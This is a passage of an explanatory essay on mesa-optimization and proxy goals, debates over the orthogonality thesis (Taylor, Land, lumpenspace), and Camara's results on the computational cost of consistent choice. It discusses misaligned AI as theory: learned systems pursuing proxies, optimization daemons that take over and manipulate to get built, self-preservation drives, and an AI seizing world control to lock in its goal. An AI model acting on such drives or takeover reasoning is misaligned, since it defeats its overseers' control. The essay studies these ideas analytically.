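θ stands for the settings that training adjusts, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the behaviour they produce. O<sub>base</sub> is the standard used in training, and O<sub>mesa</sub> is the goal the system uses in its own search. Training scores only the behaviour, so any internal goal that leads to high-scoring behaviour is good enough.

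An agent can do better by pursuing a proxy than by pursuing the real goal, because the proxy takes less thought. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which roughly selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. Humans mostly care about food, pain and company instead. An early human who cared directly about spreading its genes would have had to work out that eating and avoiding injury help in the long run. A child who stubbed a toe, for example, would have to reason that this slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker, and the time saved can go into making better plans.

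Suppose an agent has 100 seconds to choose among plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Judging a plan by the real goal takes 25 seconds, so the agent can compare four plans, and the best of four has an average value of 0.8. Judging a plan by the proxy takes one second, so the agent can compare a hundred. The best of those scores about 0.99 by the proxy. If a tenth of that is lost because the proxy is imperfect, the result is 0.89, which is still better than 0.8. With 10,000 seconds, the real goal yields nearly 1, while the proxy yields only about 0.9. So a proxy that helps a slow agent can hold back a faster one, at least when the faster one faces the same choices. Hubinger and colleagues expect more complex environments to increase the pressure towards proxies, because there is more work to save and there are more proxies to choose from.

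They also conclude that penalising slow computation may not make AI safer. The penalty may discourage training from producing a system that searches, because searching takes time. But if such a system appears anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy for the intended goal.

Proxies may also be shorter to describe. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so a human who wanted to spread it would have needed an inborn model of what it was. But food and pain are closely tied to sensory input. This fits Christiano's suspicion about sense data, although the reason is different.

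Hubinger and colleagues offer theoretical arguments and no experiments, and they describe evolution as an analogy that wouldn't survive intense scrutiny. They also think a system may start with proxies and later become better aligned with the training standard, since modelling the link between the two is useful only once the system can act on the proxies. Even taken at face value, the human case supports a weaker claim than Christiano's doubt. Humans had final goals that were easier to check from the start, rather than first wanting to spread their genes and later losing that goal. Their case is therefore evidence about which goals are likely to arise, but little evidence about whether a goal that was harder to check would have lasted.

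### One simple goal or many small ones

Some alignment researchers argue that thinking better makes goals simpler. Understanding usually means explaining more with fewer principles, and they see no sharp distinction between a mind's beliefs and its goals, since wanting something is a lot like believing that it would be good. An agent with conflicting goals also has to settle the conflicts, and if it settles each one separately, its list of exceptions keeps growing. A single principle that covers them all is tidier. At the extreme, this process would produce an agent that fills the universe with copies of some tiny pattern.

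One objection is that a shorter description may leave the goal unchanged. Suppose a program must pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. When it learns what an even number is, it can store the goal more briefly, but the goal is the same. This objection is right for numbers but less convincing when the old goal stops making sense. Someone who believed in a flat earth and wanted to reach its edge would need a different goal after learning the truth. Going into space and reaching the South Pole are both simple replacements, but neither is quite the old goal. Better understanding can change a goal in such cases, but it doesn't follow that the pressure to simplify continues until almost nothing of the goal is left. People have more complicated goals than dogs do, and an agent that cares about its present goals has a reason to resist simplifying them.

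The compression argument also leaves out speed. A doctor who learns that germs cause disease still remembers which symptoms go with measles, because working them out from biology would take far too long. Minds keep both the general principle and the facts they can use quickly. The difference between short to state and quick to apply is even larger for goals. "Have as many descendants as possible" is very short, but it would take the child with the sore toe too long to apply. So pressure for brevity differs from pressure for quick checking, and the two may favour different goals.

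When thinking time is scarcer than memory, an agent may end up with many values, each suited to its own situation. For example, a perfectly selfish person with unlimited thinking time could calculate the benefit of every favour and the risk of every lie. Real people can't calculate all this, and their friends often notice when they try. Caring about friends brings most of the same benefit with much less calculation. The need to save thinking time could also produce separate attachments to fairness at work or to keeping promises, with no single principle behind them. An AI with much more computing power might need fewer of these shortcuts, though some problems would still take too much computation to solve in full.

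### Telling a tool from a replaced goal

One objection is that a capable agent can keep a goal that is hard to check and pursue goals that are easier to check as a means to it. The paid paperclip makers treat science this way. Yudkowsky adds that if a paperclip maximiser would do better by being curious, then curiosity is a better policy for making paperclips, and the maximiser could adopt it.

Checking the proxy against the real goal needn't add much thinking time. In the example above, judging by the real goal took 25 seconds and judging by the proxy took one. If the agent makes this check once in every 500 judgments, its thinking time rises by only 5 per cent. This is a good reply when the agent can occasionally judge by its real goal. It is weaker when even one check would take too long, or when the agent uses the same faulty model to make the check. It also assumes that the agent already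 has the goal that is slow to check, whereas training may settle on a proxy before the system is capable of using one as a tool.

The two kinds of agent behave alike as long as the proxy and the real goal coincide, so telling them apart requires a situation where the proxy and the goal differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze, the doors are blue and some other objects are red. If the agent heads for the red objects, it may want red things, or it may want doors and mistakenly believe they are red. Its choice would be weak evidence of what it wants until it had learned which objects are doors and had time to think about it.

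Their sweeping robot has learned to value the act of sweeping a dusty floor, so when it gets the chance, it scatters the dust again to sweep some more. A robot that swept only to get a clean floor would have no reason to do this. Another sign is how much effort an agent will put into keeping its proxy accurate. An agent that wants a clean floor and counts sweeps only for convenience should be willing to put some effort into finding out whether the count is misleading, while one that wants the sweeps themselves has no use for that information.

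A change in behaviour can also mislead. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. When it learns that this is false, it stops cleaning. Only its beliefs have changed, though it looks as if it has lost interest in its goal.

Friendship is harder to test. Suppose someone learns that they would gain by betraying a friend and that nobody would ever find out. If they were loyal only to save themselves the calculation, they should now betray the friend, because the calculation is done. Refusing suggests that they care about the friend for the friend's own sake. But they may also refuse because people who feel certain of getting away with something are often wrong, and never reopening the question can be a very good rule for a limited thinker.

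## The case that goals and intelligence cannot be separated

When we ask whether someone is loyal for a friend's own sake or only because loyalty saves trouble, we assume that their values and beliefs are separate parts of their mind. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a rational agent this way, with degrees of belief that change with evidence and an "intrinsic utility function" that assigns values to whatever the agent ultimately cares about.

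Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that real agents' goals can be neatly separated from their intelligence. In her obliqueness thesis, she rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks more thought tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She had encountered a version of diagonality in the blog posts of the philosopher Nick Land, which she reviewed under the name jessicata in *Book review* (2024). If orthogonality is a right angle on Bostrom's graph, Taylor roughly guesses that the real relationship is 3 degrees away from full convergence. One reader suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it isn't clear what such numbers measure.

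### Consistent preferences take computation

Taylor concludes that a weak agent can't have the orderly preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern described, because no real agent can maximise expected utility exactly in a complex environment. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader could charge it a cent for each swap and repeat the cycle forever, which is called a money pump. More intelligent agents can notice such cycles and have a reason to break them. Preferences therefore become more orderly as intelligence grows, so the two aren't independent.

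This is mostly a point about how preferences fit together. An agent that loves paperclips and an agent that loves music could both become more consistent without coming to love anything else. But an agent with circular preferences must choose how to break the circle. The agent above could put tea, coffee or juice at the top by reversing a single preference, and its old preferences don't determine which. The agent would then be settling part of what it wants by thinking. An agent that starts with an explicit utility function and merely calculates badly has no such choice to make, although some functions may be harder to follow consistently than others. Whether AI systems become more consistent as they think longer is an empirical question.

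One reader asked why a limited agent's goals need to be tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor replied that tractability was Yudkowsky's condition and might be too narrow. She meant that an animal whose brain is too simple for social life probably won't have social values, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't love its beauty as mathematicians do. The reader answered that these examples are about understanding a goal, not working out how to achieve it. That seems right. The examples suggest that an agent can't want what it can't understand, as a worm can't want a job, but a mind that understands both jobs and paperclips could, as far as this argument goes, want either.

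Taylor has a better argument about capable minds. She reads strong orthogonality as implying that the length of an agent's program is roughly the length needed for its intelligence plus the length needed for its goal. But a goal takes less code to write if it can reuse concepts the mind already has. "Keep people healthy" might take fifty extra lines of code in a mind with a detailed model of people, and thousands in a mind without one. So some pairings of minds and goals need less code than others, as the weakened claim predicts. The effect may shrink at high levels of intelligence, because a mind that understands nearly everything already has most of the concepts it needs for nearly any goal.

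### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that an agent's choices don't reveal which part of it is belief and which part is value. Suppose an agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

where w is a way the world might be, P(w) is its probability, r(a,w) is the outcome of the action in that world and U is the agent's utility function. Now pick any statement e about the world. Double the weight of every world in which e is true, and halve the utility of whatever happens there:

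$$P'(w)=\frac{P(w)\,(1+[e(w)])}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w)=\frac{U(r(a,w))}{1+[e(w)]}$$

Here [e(w)] is 1 if e is true in w and 0 otherwise, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The doubling and the halving cancel:

$$\sum_{w} P'(w)\,U'(a,w)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

Every action's score is divided by the same number, so the second agent makes the same choices as the first.

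Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 points to them in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Carrying it therefore has the higher expected value, 8 points to 7.5. A second person thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent but cares half as much about what happens when it rains, so having an umbrella in the rain is worth only 4 points to them. Carrying it still has the higher expected value, 6.4 points to 6. Both carry umbrellas, so you can't tell from their choices which of them cares more about rain and which thinks it is more likely.

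Taylor writes the altered utility as a function of the outcome alone, but the halving depends on the state of the world. The sums match only if utility can depend on that state directly, or if every outcome shows whether e was true. Getting soaked shows that it rained, for example, but receiving ten euros doesn't. Suppose an agent cares only about money and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Offered a free ticket that pays ten euros if it rains or one that pays ten euros if it stays dry, it takes the dry-weather ticket. Doubling the weight of rain raises its probability to 57 per cent, and an agent with that belief takes the rain ticket, provided that ten euros are worth the same to it in any weather. So an agent's choices can be used to separate its beliefs from its values when some prizes are worth the same to it in every state.

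Demski had explored the same link in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*. An agent that has to choose only between events, not arbitrary gambles, can have an expected value for everything without having a utility function.

Taylor infers from the duality that strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for values, since it is unlikely to hold for beliefs. She rightly considers this weaker than her argument from consistency, because a programmer who stores probabilities and utilities in separate files knows which is which, even if nobody watching the machine could tell.

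The duality shows that Yudkowsky's payment argument replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about aliens. Taylor thinks the belief is most like a final goal if the payment comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe. As people became more intelligent, they would revise their views about which aliens are honest and what counts as a paperclip. An agent that simply wants paperclips doesn't need to judge whether aliens are honest, but it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

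### Questions that thinking settles without proof

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, such as a 10 per cent chance for each possible value of the trillionth digit of pi. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of computer programs trade shares in statements and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. The price of a share serves as the statement's probability. A program that detects a pattern makes money and moves prices towards its predictions. The method is far too slow for practical use, but Taylor treats it as the best theoretical model of how a limited reasoner improves with more thought.

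Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. Their prices can settle at different levels in different markets, as long as they are consistent with the other prices in the same market. Two reasoners could therefore think forever and still disagree, which counts against diagonality. But these prices still change as the market makes them consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. So one can't mark off part of the system as its unchanging values.

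Taylor then suggests adding a symbol for utility to the language, so that the programs also trade statements about how good outcomes are. With more thought, these judgments become more consistent, and some change. Similarly, a person may think that rewards should go both to those who worked hardest and to those who need them most. After years of thought, they may reach a firm view about how to balance the two, even though no proof or observation forced them to.

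One reader replied that strong orthogonality already allows for this. If the best way to achieve a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the question of how to achieve it is undecidable too, and that is part of the goal's difficulty. People can also act on evidence that falls short of proof. Taylor answered that she was arguing against diagonality as well as strong orthogonality, and the reader acknowledged having misread her on this point.

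The reply still works for a goal with a fixed definition. If "utility" means the number of paperclips ever made, more thinking only reveals what the definition implies. The reply works less well if the thinking also fills in the definition, as in the fairness example, because nobody could have measured the difficulty of a goal that was still incomplete. Taylor's argument therefore applies to agents whose goals are partly undefined, which probably include people and any AI that learned its goals from examples.

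### Goals in outdated terms

A better understanding of the world can also change the terms in which an agent states its goals, as it would for someone who wanted to reach the edge of a flat earth. Taylor calls these terms an ontology, meaning a theory of what exists. Relativity raises a similar problem for someone who wants two clocks, on two planets, to start at the same moment. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same moment, and none of them is uniquely right. The person has to choose whose standard to use, and the original goal doesn't determine that choice.

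Taylor points out that new theories in physics have changed the structure of old ones rather than only adding detail, so an old goal has to be warped to fit the new terms. Finding the translation that warps it least requires a measure of warping, and she thinks the choice of measure is itself a matter of preference. She has looked at existing proposals, including one from MIRI, and isn't convinced that a satisfactory solution exists. A reader thought this was very weak evidence, since someone might yet discover a general method for translating values between any two ontologies. Taylor has said she would change her mind if that happened.

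How much this matters depends on the size of the warp. If the planets are 200 million kilometres apart and approaching each other at 10 kilometres a second, their standards of simultaneity differ by about a fiftieth of a second. Most people who wanted the clocks to start together would accept either standard. An agent with enormous power and a very exact goal might be affected more, because small differences in what counts as a paperclip could lead it to build very different things. Even then, it would have moved from one strange goal to another, which is little progress towards convergence.

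### Minds with no separate place for values

The division into beliefs and values may also fail inside the machine. Taylor describes what alignment researchers call optimization daemons, parts of a system that develop aims of their own and take over. For instance, one of the trading programs in a logical inductor might manipulate prices to get itself built in the real world. She takes such cases as evidence that any workable division will look quite different from the obvious one. A reader was confident that engineers could design a defence against daemons, though nobody has shown how to do this in general.

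Human brains are also hard to divide into values and intelligence. The parts that seem to hold values also learn from experience, and people form some of their values by talking and reading. The philosopher Peter Singer rejected much of ordinary morality after thinking about it, and Taylor suggests that thinking often makes values more symmetrical in this way. But some people think hard about ethics, conclude there are no moral facts, and keep the values they had.

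*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that engineers could build a machine for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one machine could switch between arbitrary goals while operating, as a planning program can if its world model, planner and reward are separate components. The brain is good evidence that an intelligent system can lack orthogonality at runtime, but much weaker evidence about orthogonality in design. Taylor says that her argument from the brain is more about human values than about orthogonality in general.

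### Land's will to think

Land goes further than Taylor by arguing that changes in values have a direction. He starts from the drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Most researchers see these drives only as means to other goals. In a passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land replies that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He adds that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful means. For Land, the greatest of these drives is the drive to become more intelligent, which he calls the will to think.

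Finding such drives in an AI wouldn't show that Land is right, because, as *The Selfish Machine* points out, they are useful for so many goals that we can expect them even in systems that natural selection never shaped. His historical claim is more interesting, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. If our ancestors first valued friends because friends were useful, a means did become an end, as did eating, play and looking after children. Means can therefore turn into many different ends, and intelligence is only one of them. Pollack grants that Land may be right about where values come from, but replies that if nature has no higher purpose, people are free to choose any goals they like.

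Land also changes the story of Gandhi's pill so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might revise his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because we should trust nothing above intelligence to tell us what to do. One reader objected that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would mean. Taylor replied that in practice this thinking would change his values too, though she still considers Land overconfident.

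### Whether competition punishes narrow goals

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) turned Land's view into an argument about computation. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. But besides learning enough science and strategy to beat its rivals, a paperclip maximiser must keep "paperclip" meaningful through every change in its understanding of the world, go on wanting paperclips after learning that it does so by an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. These extra tasks take computation that a rival that values intelligence and power directly can use to get more of both.

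The obvious reply is Arbital's argument that means are almost as easy to pursue as ends. lumpenspace accepts this but says competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as it reflects and meets surprises.

lumpenspace's argument needs the computation required to keep a goal to grow roughly in proportion to the agent's total computation, but the essay doesn't estimate how it grows. Suppose that translating "paperclip" into new terms takes a million units of computation. That is a tenth of the total for an agent with ten million units, but only 0.01% for one with ten billion, so a fixed amount like this would hardly matter for a large agent. If keeping the goal always takes the same share of the total, the disadvantage compounds, as it did for the agent that grew a little more slowly than a hoarder.

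Thinking uses resources, which can also put intelligence at a disadvantage, because competition removes any intelligence that doesn't gain at least as much as it uses. Ants do very well without much of it. One reader imagined simple machines that spread through space like locusts, consuming whatever energy they find and thinking as little as possible. Taylor and lumpenspace answered that intelligence often gains more resources than it uses, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a good answer while there are new resources and techniques to discover, but the machines become more plausible if the discoveries run out.

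lumpenspace finds some support in human history. Evolution gave people a taste for exploring the next valley and for gaining status, and their descendants built particle accelerators and ruined their lives over chess. On this account, intelligence stretched the old drives into something broader. But the same people still like sugar, and a taste for chess is as narrow as a taste for paperclips.

An AI with a narrow goal may also need to win only once, because if it gained control of the world, it could stop all competition and keep its goal, however inefficient. lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux, and answers that such an AI would still have to repair itself, watch for threats and control its descendants, all of which take intelligence. In a comment, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds without escaping the pressure to adapt. However, an AI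 can be good at all this without valuing intelligence for its own sake. It can also know where its goal came from and still keep it, just as people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and don't love them any less.

### What would count against the selection argument

lumpenspace lists five findings that would weaken the case:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
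- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- In complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow targets.
- Reflection doesn't generally unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A single AI locks in a simple goal before competition can affect it.

The third would be the easiest to test, at least in simulations. The last would not settle what competition does in the long run, as lumpenspace acknowledges, though the long run might never arrive.

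Several readers complained that the essay attacks a claim nobody holds. They take strong orthogonality to be about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, perhaps in a universe with no competitors. On their reading, it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or survive competition, a claim one of them called trivially false. They also pointed out that discussions of the thesis have long covered changes of ontology.

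They are right about Yudkowsky's definition, but people also use the orthogonality thesis more loosely. In one small poll about what it implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. Taylor said that people often cite it against anyone who suggests that an AI would adopt a more complex goal than paperclips, although weak orthogonality doesn't justify that inference. Another reader proposed calling the looser claim "empirical orthogonality" and keeping the old name for the original thesis.

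Competition could refute the looser claim without refuting Yudkowsky's. If rivals took all of a paperclip maximiser's resources, narrow goals would become rarer, but the maximiser might have wanted paperclips throughout.

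## Must a goal split into parts to be pursued consistently?

Circular preferences can cost an agent money, so it has a reason to make them consistent. *Computationally Tractable Choice*, by the economist Modibo Camara (2021), examines how much computation consistency takes when there are many decisions to make. For many goals, an agent with a realistic amount of time can choose consistently only if the goal splits into parts that it can judge separately. The paper won two awards at a 2022 conference on economics and computation, and according to Camara's website the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked for a revised version. In October 2026 one of the paper's assumptions turned out to be false, which weakens some of its theorems but not others.

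### Many decisions at once

Camara's agent makes n decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of n firms. Each decision offers a few options, and each option is a gamble whose payoff depends on a random event. The same event can affect many decisions, as a hot summer affects sales of both ice cream and heating oil. The result is a list of payoffs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility function assigns a number to the whole list.

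In the menus that matter most for the theorems, the agent's choice in one decision never limits its options in another, as a shared budget would. Camara also assumes that the agent gets a plain description of every gamble. Both assumptions make the agent's task easier, but the combinations still multiply as they did for the committee with interacting proposals.

The agent's choices count as consistent if they always maximise the expected value of a single continuous utility function. They count as tractable if some algorithm can produce them in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This standard is generous, since it would allow a method that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps, which no machine could finish even for ten decisions. So if an agent provably can't meet it, the obstacle is serious, at least for large problems.

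Some goals make the task easy. A utility function is additively separable if it has the form

$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \ldots + u_n(x_n)$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the same event affects several of the parts. An agent whose utility function is such a sum can therefore pick the best option in each decision without considering the others. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing.

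### Goals that treat every decision alike

The simplest theorem covers symmetric utility functions, where it doesn't matter which decision a payoff came from. An investor who cares only about total income has such a function, because a euro from one firm is as good as a euro from another. By Theorem 1, if P ≠ NP, an agent's choices can be consistent, tractable and symmetric only in the easy case, where its utility function is additively separable.

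There is a simple test for whether a symmetric function is separable. For any two payoffs a and b, and however the other decisions turn out, it must be true that

$$u(a,a,\ldots)+u(b,b,\ldots)=u(a,b,\ldots)+u(b,a,\ldots)$$

Suppose there are only two decisions, with a = 1 and b = 0. The function x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> passes because 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, but (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> fails because 4 + 0 ≠ 1 + 1.

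The test is whether the agent cares if its payoffs arrive together. Suppose one coin toss settles both decisions. The agent can choose to get both payoffs on heads and neither on tails, or exactly one payoff however the coin lands. Both options average one unit, so an agent that wants the largest total is indifferent. An agent with the squared function prefers the chance of getting both payoffs at once. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total prefers the guaranteed single payoff, since a certain utility of 1 is better than an even chance of about 1.41.

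An agent that cares about this has to consider how its gambles fit together, and Camara shows that this can be as hard as a standard NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT. The problem gives you a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each of the form "this or that", and asks you to satisfy as many as possible. For example, a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Cy and has four wishes:

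- Ann or Bob comes.
- Ann stays away or Cy comes.
- Bob stays away or Cy stays away.
- Ann stays away or Bob stays away.

To turn this into gambles, draw one wish at random. The decision about Ann offers two gambles. "Invite Ann" pays 1 if her coming satisfies the wish drawn, and "leave Ann out" pays 1 if her absence satisfies it. Bob and Cy get the same treatment. Now give the agent the utility function max(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>), so that it wants at least one of its gambles to pay and gets nothing extra if several do. That happens exactly when its guest list satisfies the wish drawn. With m wishes,

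$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\ldots,X_n)] = \frac{\text{number of wishes satisfied}}{m}$$

so the choices that maximise expected utility also solve the host's problem. If the agent could always find them in polynomial time, it could solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time too, and P would equal NP.

Judging each guest separately doesn't work here. Leaving Ann out satisfies two wishes and inviting her satisfies one, so the host leaves her out. The same goes for Bob. But then the wish for one of them to come isn't met, and the host satisfies only three of the four wishes. Inviting Ann and Cy without Bob satisfies all four.

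The proof has to work for every symmetric function that isn't separable, and most are harder to handle than the maximum. With the squared function, a wish satisfied twice would count for 4 and a wish satisfied once for 1. Camara avoids this by splitting the event for each wish into three parts and changing one payoff to √(2/3), or about 0.82. A satisfied wish is then worth about 1.56 whether it is satisfied once or twice, and an unsatisfied one about 0.67.

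The theorem implies that an investor who cares only about total income must have a straight-line utility function, which means being indifferent to risk. A cautious one can't choose consistently in every case unless P = NP.

The theorem favours goals whose parts don't affect one another's value, whatever those goals are about. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible from its thousand factories passes the test, because the factories' outputs add up. An agent that wants at least a million paperclips, and nothing beyond that, fails, because if two factories each make half a million or nothing, their output is worth something only when both succeed. Similarly, wanting the largest total of happiness passes, but wanting people to be equally happy fails. So the theorem gives no general advantage to simple or strange goals over humane ones.

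Many of these cases are difficult only because the payoffs are uncertain. If every payoff were certain and more were always better, the agent could take the largest payoff in each decision, whatever the shape of its utility function.

### Choosing a home before choosing goods

Most people's goals aren't symmetric. Camara imagines someone deciding where to live and how much to buy of various goods, such as petrol, snow boots and swimsuits. The value of each good depends little on the others, but it does depend on where the person lives. Petrol is more useful in Los Angeles and snow boots in Chicago. The utility function therefore isn't additively separable, and the person can't treat petrol and boots as unrelated, because a petrol shortage might lead them to choose Chicago instead of Los Angeles and so need boots.

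The person can still choose quickly by working out the best choice for every good in each possible home, then comparing the homes. With ten cities and twenty goods, each with two options, this takes about 400 evaluations, while checking every combination would take more than ten million. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing, because what the person considers together changes as the choice proceeds.

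To say which goals allow this, Camara draws an inseparability graph. It has a dot for each decision, and a line joins decisions i and j unless the utility function has the form

$$u(x) = u_i(x_i, x_{-ij}) + u_j(x_j, x_{-ij})$$

where x<sub>−ij</sub> stands for the results of all the other decisions. In words, there is no line if, once everything else is settled, the agent can judge i and j separately. For the person choosing a home, the graph is a star with the home in the middle and a line to each good.

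The Hadwiger number of a graph measures how entangled it is. It is the largest number of dots, every pair joined, that you can get by deleting dots and lines and by merging two joined dots into one that keeps the lines of both. For a star it is 2, however many goods there are. (The paper gives 1, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) If every decision affects the value of every other, it is n.

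A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. Logarithms grow very slowly; the base-2 logarithm is about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. The definition uses a logarithm because the time needed to search a group of decisions doubles with each yes-or-no decision added to it. A shopper with a thousand yes-or-no decisions in separate groups of ten has to check about a hundred thousand combinations, which is easy. If all thousand belonged to one group, the shopper would have to check 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations.

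Under a hardness assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, consistent and tractable choices always reveal a Hadwiger separable utility function (Theorem 2). Conversely, if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and its value is easy to compute for any given outcome, some tractable method maximises its expected value when the options in each decision don't limit the others (Theorem 3). For symmetric functions, Hadwiger separability reduces to additive separability, because the graph has either no lines or a line between every pair of points.

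Theorem 3 seems to count too many goals as tractable, however. Suppose the decisions lie on a large square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours. A graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, so this goal would count as Hadwiger separable at any size. But finding the lowest-energy arrangement of small magnets on a flat grid in an external field, a physics problem with the same structure, is NP-hard. This problem can be turned into gambles much as the guest list was. If that is right, some goals pass the Hadwiger test but are still intractable, and the test should be stricter. The examples of the home and the shopping groups still hold, because one can count their steps directly.

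### The assumptions in December 2026

For Theorem 2, Camara assumed a version of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. In Camara's version, this holds even if the algorithm is given a hint of reasonable length that depends only on the size of the problem.

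This is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential in n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon released a paper of its own, and that two computer scientists posted simpler proofs. By the end of November there was a further one, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as simpler than the original proofs. The algorithm needs no hint, so it refutes the version that Theorem 2 uses.

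The theorem may still be true, even though its proof can no longer rely on its original assumption. Camara's paper also has a weaker result that assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT with such a hint, which nobody has refuted. This weaker result rules out consistent and tractable choice when the Hadwiger number grows like a fixed power of n, such as its square root. With a million decisions, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 20, which leaves a wide gap that the original theorem covered and the weaker result doesn't.

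Part of the gap could be closed. Computational Complexity notes that the new algorithm is far from solving 3-SAT in 2 to the power n<sup>o(1)</sup> steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. If no algorithm can do that, even with a hint, Camara's argument should still limit the Hadwiger number to some power of the logarithm.

The refutation also doesn't help a real agent choose faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

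Theorem 1 assumes only that P ≠ NP. Whether this is true was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP.

After an autumn in which other widely held hardness assumptions fell, it is fair to ask how much evidence such a poll provides. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note, written about two years earlier, comparing the grounds for P ≠ NP with those for a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers on a list that add up to zero. Many people had tried and failed to find fast methods for 3SUM and for 3-SAT. But 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would have sweeping consequences that a fast method for 3SUM would not. The writer thought this was a better reason than the record of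 failures and wished 3SUM had something like it. The 3SUM conjecture has since been shown to be false. The better reason for believing P ≠ NP still stands, though it isn't a proof either.

### Consistent or effective

So far the question has been which goals an agent can pursue perfectly. Theorem 4 concerns an agent that can't pursue its goal perfectly and settles for doing fairly well. It shows that, for many goals, such an agent does very badly if it keeps its choices consistent by following a simpler utility function close to its own.

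Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected square root of its total payoff. It faces 98 decisions, all settled by one spin of a wheel with 100 equal slots. Each decision has its own slot, and slots 99 and 100 are shared. In every decision the agent can take a private gamble, which pays 1 if the wheel stops at that decision's own slot, or a shared gamble, which pays 1 if it stops at either shared slot. An agent that judges each decision separately always takes the shared gamble, because it is twice as likely to pay. This gives it a 2 per cent chance of 98 payoffs and otherwise nothing, which is worth 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. Always taking the private gamble would give it a 98 per cent chance of exactly one payoff, which is worth 0.98. The agent therefore gets about a fifth of the value it could have had, and with 9,998 decisions and a wheel of 10,000 slots it would get about a fiftieth.

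A cleverer agent might avoid this trap by linking some of its decisions. But if its choices are consistent and tractable, its inseparability graph must be sparse, and a sparse graph always contains a large set of dots with no lines between them. Camara builds the wheel for the decisions in that set. As n grows, the agent's guaranteed share of the best payoff falls to zero.

The proof covers any goal that is symmetric, always increases with each payoff, and grows more slowly than the number of payoffs by at least a fixed power of that number. It assumes that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, even with a hint. One step also cites Theorem 2, but the weaker result that survived that theorem's refutation seems to be enough for this step, though the share would then fall more slowly.

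Some of the same goals have tractable methods that guarantee at least half of the best payoff in every case, but the choices those methods produce don't maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. Camara calls this a trilemma because an agent pursuing these goals can be tractable and consistent, tractable and reasonably effective, or, with unlimited time, consistent and effective, but it can't be tractable, consistent and reasonably effective at once.

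Camara argues that an agent's inconsistency need not make it do worse on other decisions. The agent can run both the consistent method and the effective one, judge each result by its real goal, and take the better. This combined method never does worse than the consistent method on any set of decisions, and on some it does much better. Its choices look irrational only because the agent applies different standards to different sets of decisions.

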